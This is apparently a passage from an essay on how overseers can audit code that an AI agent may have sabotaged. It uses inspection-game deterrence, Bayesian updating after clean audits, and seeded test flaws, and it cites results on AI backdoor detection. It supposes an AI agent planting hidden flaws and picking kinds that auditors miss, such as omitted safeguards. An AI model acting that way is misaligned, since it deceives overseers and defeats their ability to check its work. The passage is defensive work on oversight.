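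Inspection can also deter. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, compares what a violator gains by getting away with it, d, with what the violator loses if caught, b. If the chance of detection is q, breaking the rules does not pay when b × q is greater than d × (1 − q), or:

q > d / (b + d)

A review of everything with 60% recall deters a saboteur whose gain from succeeding is less than one and a half times the loss from being caught. The 100-unit sample has a 6% chance of detection, so it deters only if the loss is about 16 times the gain. Avenhaus and von Stengel both find that an inspector can do better by credibly announcing the inspection policy while keeping the random choices secret. These results apply to states and fare dodgers, who have something to lose. Nobody knows how far they apply to an AI agent, and the overseer may have no penalty that would affect its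 behaviour.

### Updating after a clean audit

Examining all the code would prove that it has no planted flaws only if the examination were perfect. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the same point about animal disease. Certainty would require a perfect test on every animal, so officials have to calculate how much doubt is left.

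Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the code contains a planted flaw, and let r now be the chance that the whole audit would find it. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either there is a flaw and the audit misses it, with probability π(1 − r), or there is no flaw, with probability 1 − π. These add up to 1 − πr, so the probability of a planted flaw after a clean audit is:

π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

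For a prior of 1% and r = 0.6, this is 0.004 / 0.994, or about 0.4%. Other audits give:

| Chance that the audit would find the flaw | Probability of a planted flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 6% (100 of 1,000 units at 60% recall) | 0.94% |
| 60% (every unit at 60% recall) | 0.40% |
| 95% | 0.05% |

The prior matters as much as the audit. If the overseer already has reason to suspect the agent and starts with a 50% probability of sabotage, the same clean audit with r = 0.6 lowers it to 29%.

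The calculation depends on an accurate value for r, the auditors' recall for planted flaws. If the overseer knows only their recall for accidental defects, the probability of a flaw after a clean audit could be anything up to the original 1%, because a saboteur may have found a kind of flaw that the auditors never notice. More audits of the same kind don't solve this, because they would miss the same flaw. If the auditors' recall for the planted flaw is equally likely to be 90% or zero, one clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw from 1% to 0.55%, but further clean audits can't bring it below 0.5%.

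The search for Air France Flight 447 had this problem. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, and ships spent 31 days listening for its flight recorders' beacons without hearing them. Stone, Keller and colleagues later used Bayes' rule to lower the probability of each location according to how likely the earlier searches were to have found the wreck there (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). Their map guided the search that found the wreck in April 2011, after one week of underwater work. Welsh notes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the ships seem to have covered the crash site, but the beacons had failed.

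The beacons' silence was therefore not evidence that the wreckage lay outside that area. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), one of the analysts agrees that a single calculation covering both working and failed beacons would have been better than two separate maps. An overseer's calculation should likewise include the possibility that the audit can't detect the flaw at all.

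### Test flaws from an independent team

Unlike the searchers, an overseer can test the audit beforehand. The test uses seeding, as described earlier, but the people who write the flaws try to hide them instead of imitating accidents. These people should be independent of both the auditors and the code's author. A model suspected of sabotage shouldn't write the flaws, since it could supply easy ones and make the audit look better than it is. The auditors should receive the seeded units mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing how many are seeded.

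The software company Quesma and the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk created a public test of this kind. They hid backdoors in network programs such as web servers and had AI agents search the compiled files without the source code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that, among the best models from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors but also raised alarms on 17% of clean programs, while GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms. If a search finds 49% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers a 1% prior probability of a backdoor only to 0.51%. Newer models may do better, and auditors who have the source code face a different task.

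Recall also depends heavily on the kind of flaw. In *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases*, auditors were noticeably better at finding logic errors than misleading design choices. The best AI auditor and people with AI help each found about half of the planted flaws within five guesses.

Suppose a team writes 40 test flaws and the auditors find 24, or 60%. The 95% interval for recall runs from 45% to 74%, so a clean audit lowers the 1% prior to between 0.27% and 0.56%. But suppose 20 of the flaws were logic errors, of which the auditors found 19, and 20 were missing safeguards, of which they found five. A saboteur who knows this will leave out a safeguard. Recall for missing safeguards is only 25%, so the probability after a clean audit is 0.75%. The overseer should use the lowest recall for any kind of flaw that the saboteur could plausibly plant, and have the team write enough flaws of each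 kind to measure it.

The team can only test the kinds of flaw it has thought of. If the overseer thinks there is an even chance that a saboteur would use an untested kind that the auditors would never notice, an audit with 60% recall for the tested kinds has only a 30% chance of finding the flaw, and a clean result leaves a 0.7% probability of sabotage. The 40 test flaws can't confirm the overseer's guess of an even chance. A second team, paid for each flaw that gets past the auditors, may uncover kinds the first team missed, but it won't show how many others remain.
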